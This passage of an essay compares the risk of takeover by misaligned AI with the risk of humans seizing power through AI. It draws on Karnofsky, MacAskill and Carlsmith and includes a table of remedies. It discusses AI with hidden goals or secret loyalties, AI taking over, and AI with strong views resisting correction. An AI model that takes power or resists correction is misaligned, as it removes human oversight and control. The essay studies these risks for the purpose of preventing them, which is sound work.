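That comfort would disappear if the dictator achieved lock-in. Karnofsky warns that a ruler who was a digital person, a computer copy of a human mind, could permanently control much of the galaxy. A misaligned superintelligence would probably be at least as hard to remove, since it would have no human successors or disloyal officials. Gradual disempowerment might be reversible at first, but each step would weaken the institutions people would use to reverse it.

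It is less clear which danger people neglect more. Karnofsky complained in 2021 that the world was extremely short of people who took misalignment seriously, partly because it sounded like science fiction. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill observes that plenty of people work to protect democracy but often overlook how AI could threaten it. Developers could make AI loyal to a leader instead of to the law, or give it secret, undetectable loyalties. MacAskill thinks officials neglect space governance because they consider rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years vanishingly unlikely.

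Some remedies would reduce both dangers, while others would reduce one and increase the other.

| Remedy | Effect on the risk from misaligned AI | Effect on the risk of human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI development by agreement | Gives researchers more time | Gives other countries and institutions time to react |
| Test AI for hidden goals and loyalties | Could reveal goals that nobody intended | Could reveal loyalty to one person |
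| Train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally | Could also stop it from seizing power itself | Deprives a plotter of help |
| Train AI to obey its owner in everything | Reduces the risk if it works | Makes a coup easier |
| Let one country or project get far ahead | Leaves time for caution | Concentrates power |
| Spread powerful AI among many developers | May intensify the race | Makes it harder for anyone to dominate |

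The third remedy looks especially useful because developers might not have to solve the whole problem of human values first. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safe AI needs to reject opportunities to go rogue, but does not need to want the same long-term future as people. An honest accountant similarly refuses to steal, no matter what the money could be used for. An AI that reliably refused to seize power for itself or for its owner would protect against both kinds of takeover.

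MacAskill would also like developers to give AI good values as insurance. If the AI took over anyway, it might do so without violence, leave people a flourishing society on Earth and use the rest of the universe for something worthwhile. But an AI with strong views about how the future should go might have more reason to resist correction, which would make a takeover more likely.

He also suggests paying AI systems for their work and giving them rights. This could slow development and reduce the systems' incentive to take over, and it would be good in itself if they turned out to have interests that matter morally. But governments would find it hard to check whether other countries were doing the same, and any country that adopted these measures alone would fall behind.

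MacAskill prefers that projects far ahead of their competitors divide power internally. A coalition of democracies could balance its members against one another, or a single leading country could spread its AI work across several companies and adopt strong safeguards against a coup. Either arrangement would keep some of the extra time that a lead provides without giving one person all the power.

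Rivals could also reduce both dangers by guaranteeing the loser a share. In the first example, raising the value of a rival's victory from 0 to 0.9 reduces the extra risk worth taking from 34 points to 2.8.
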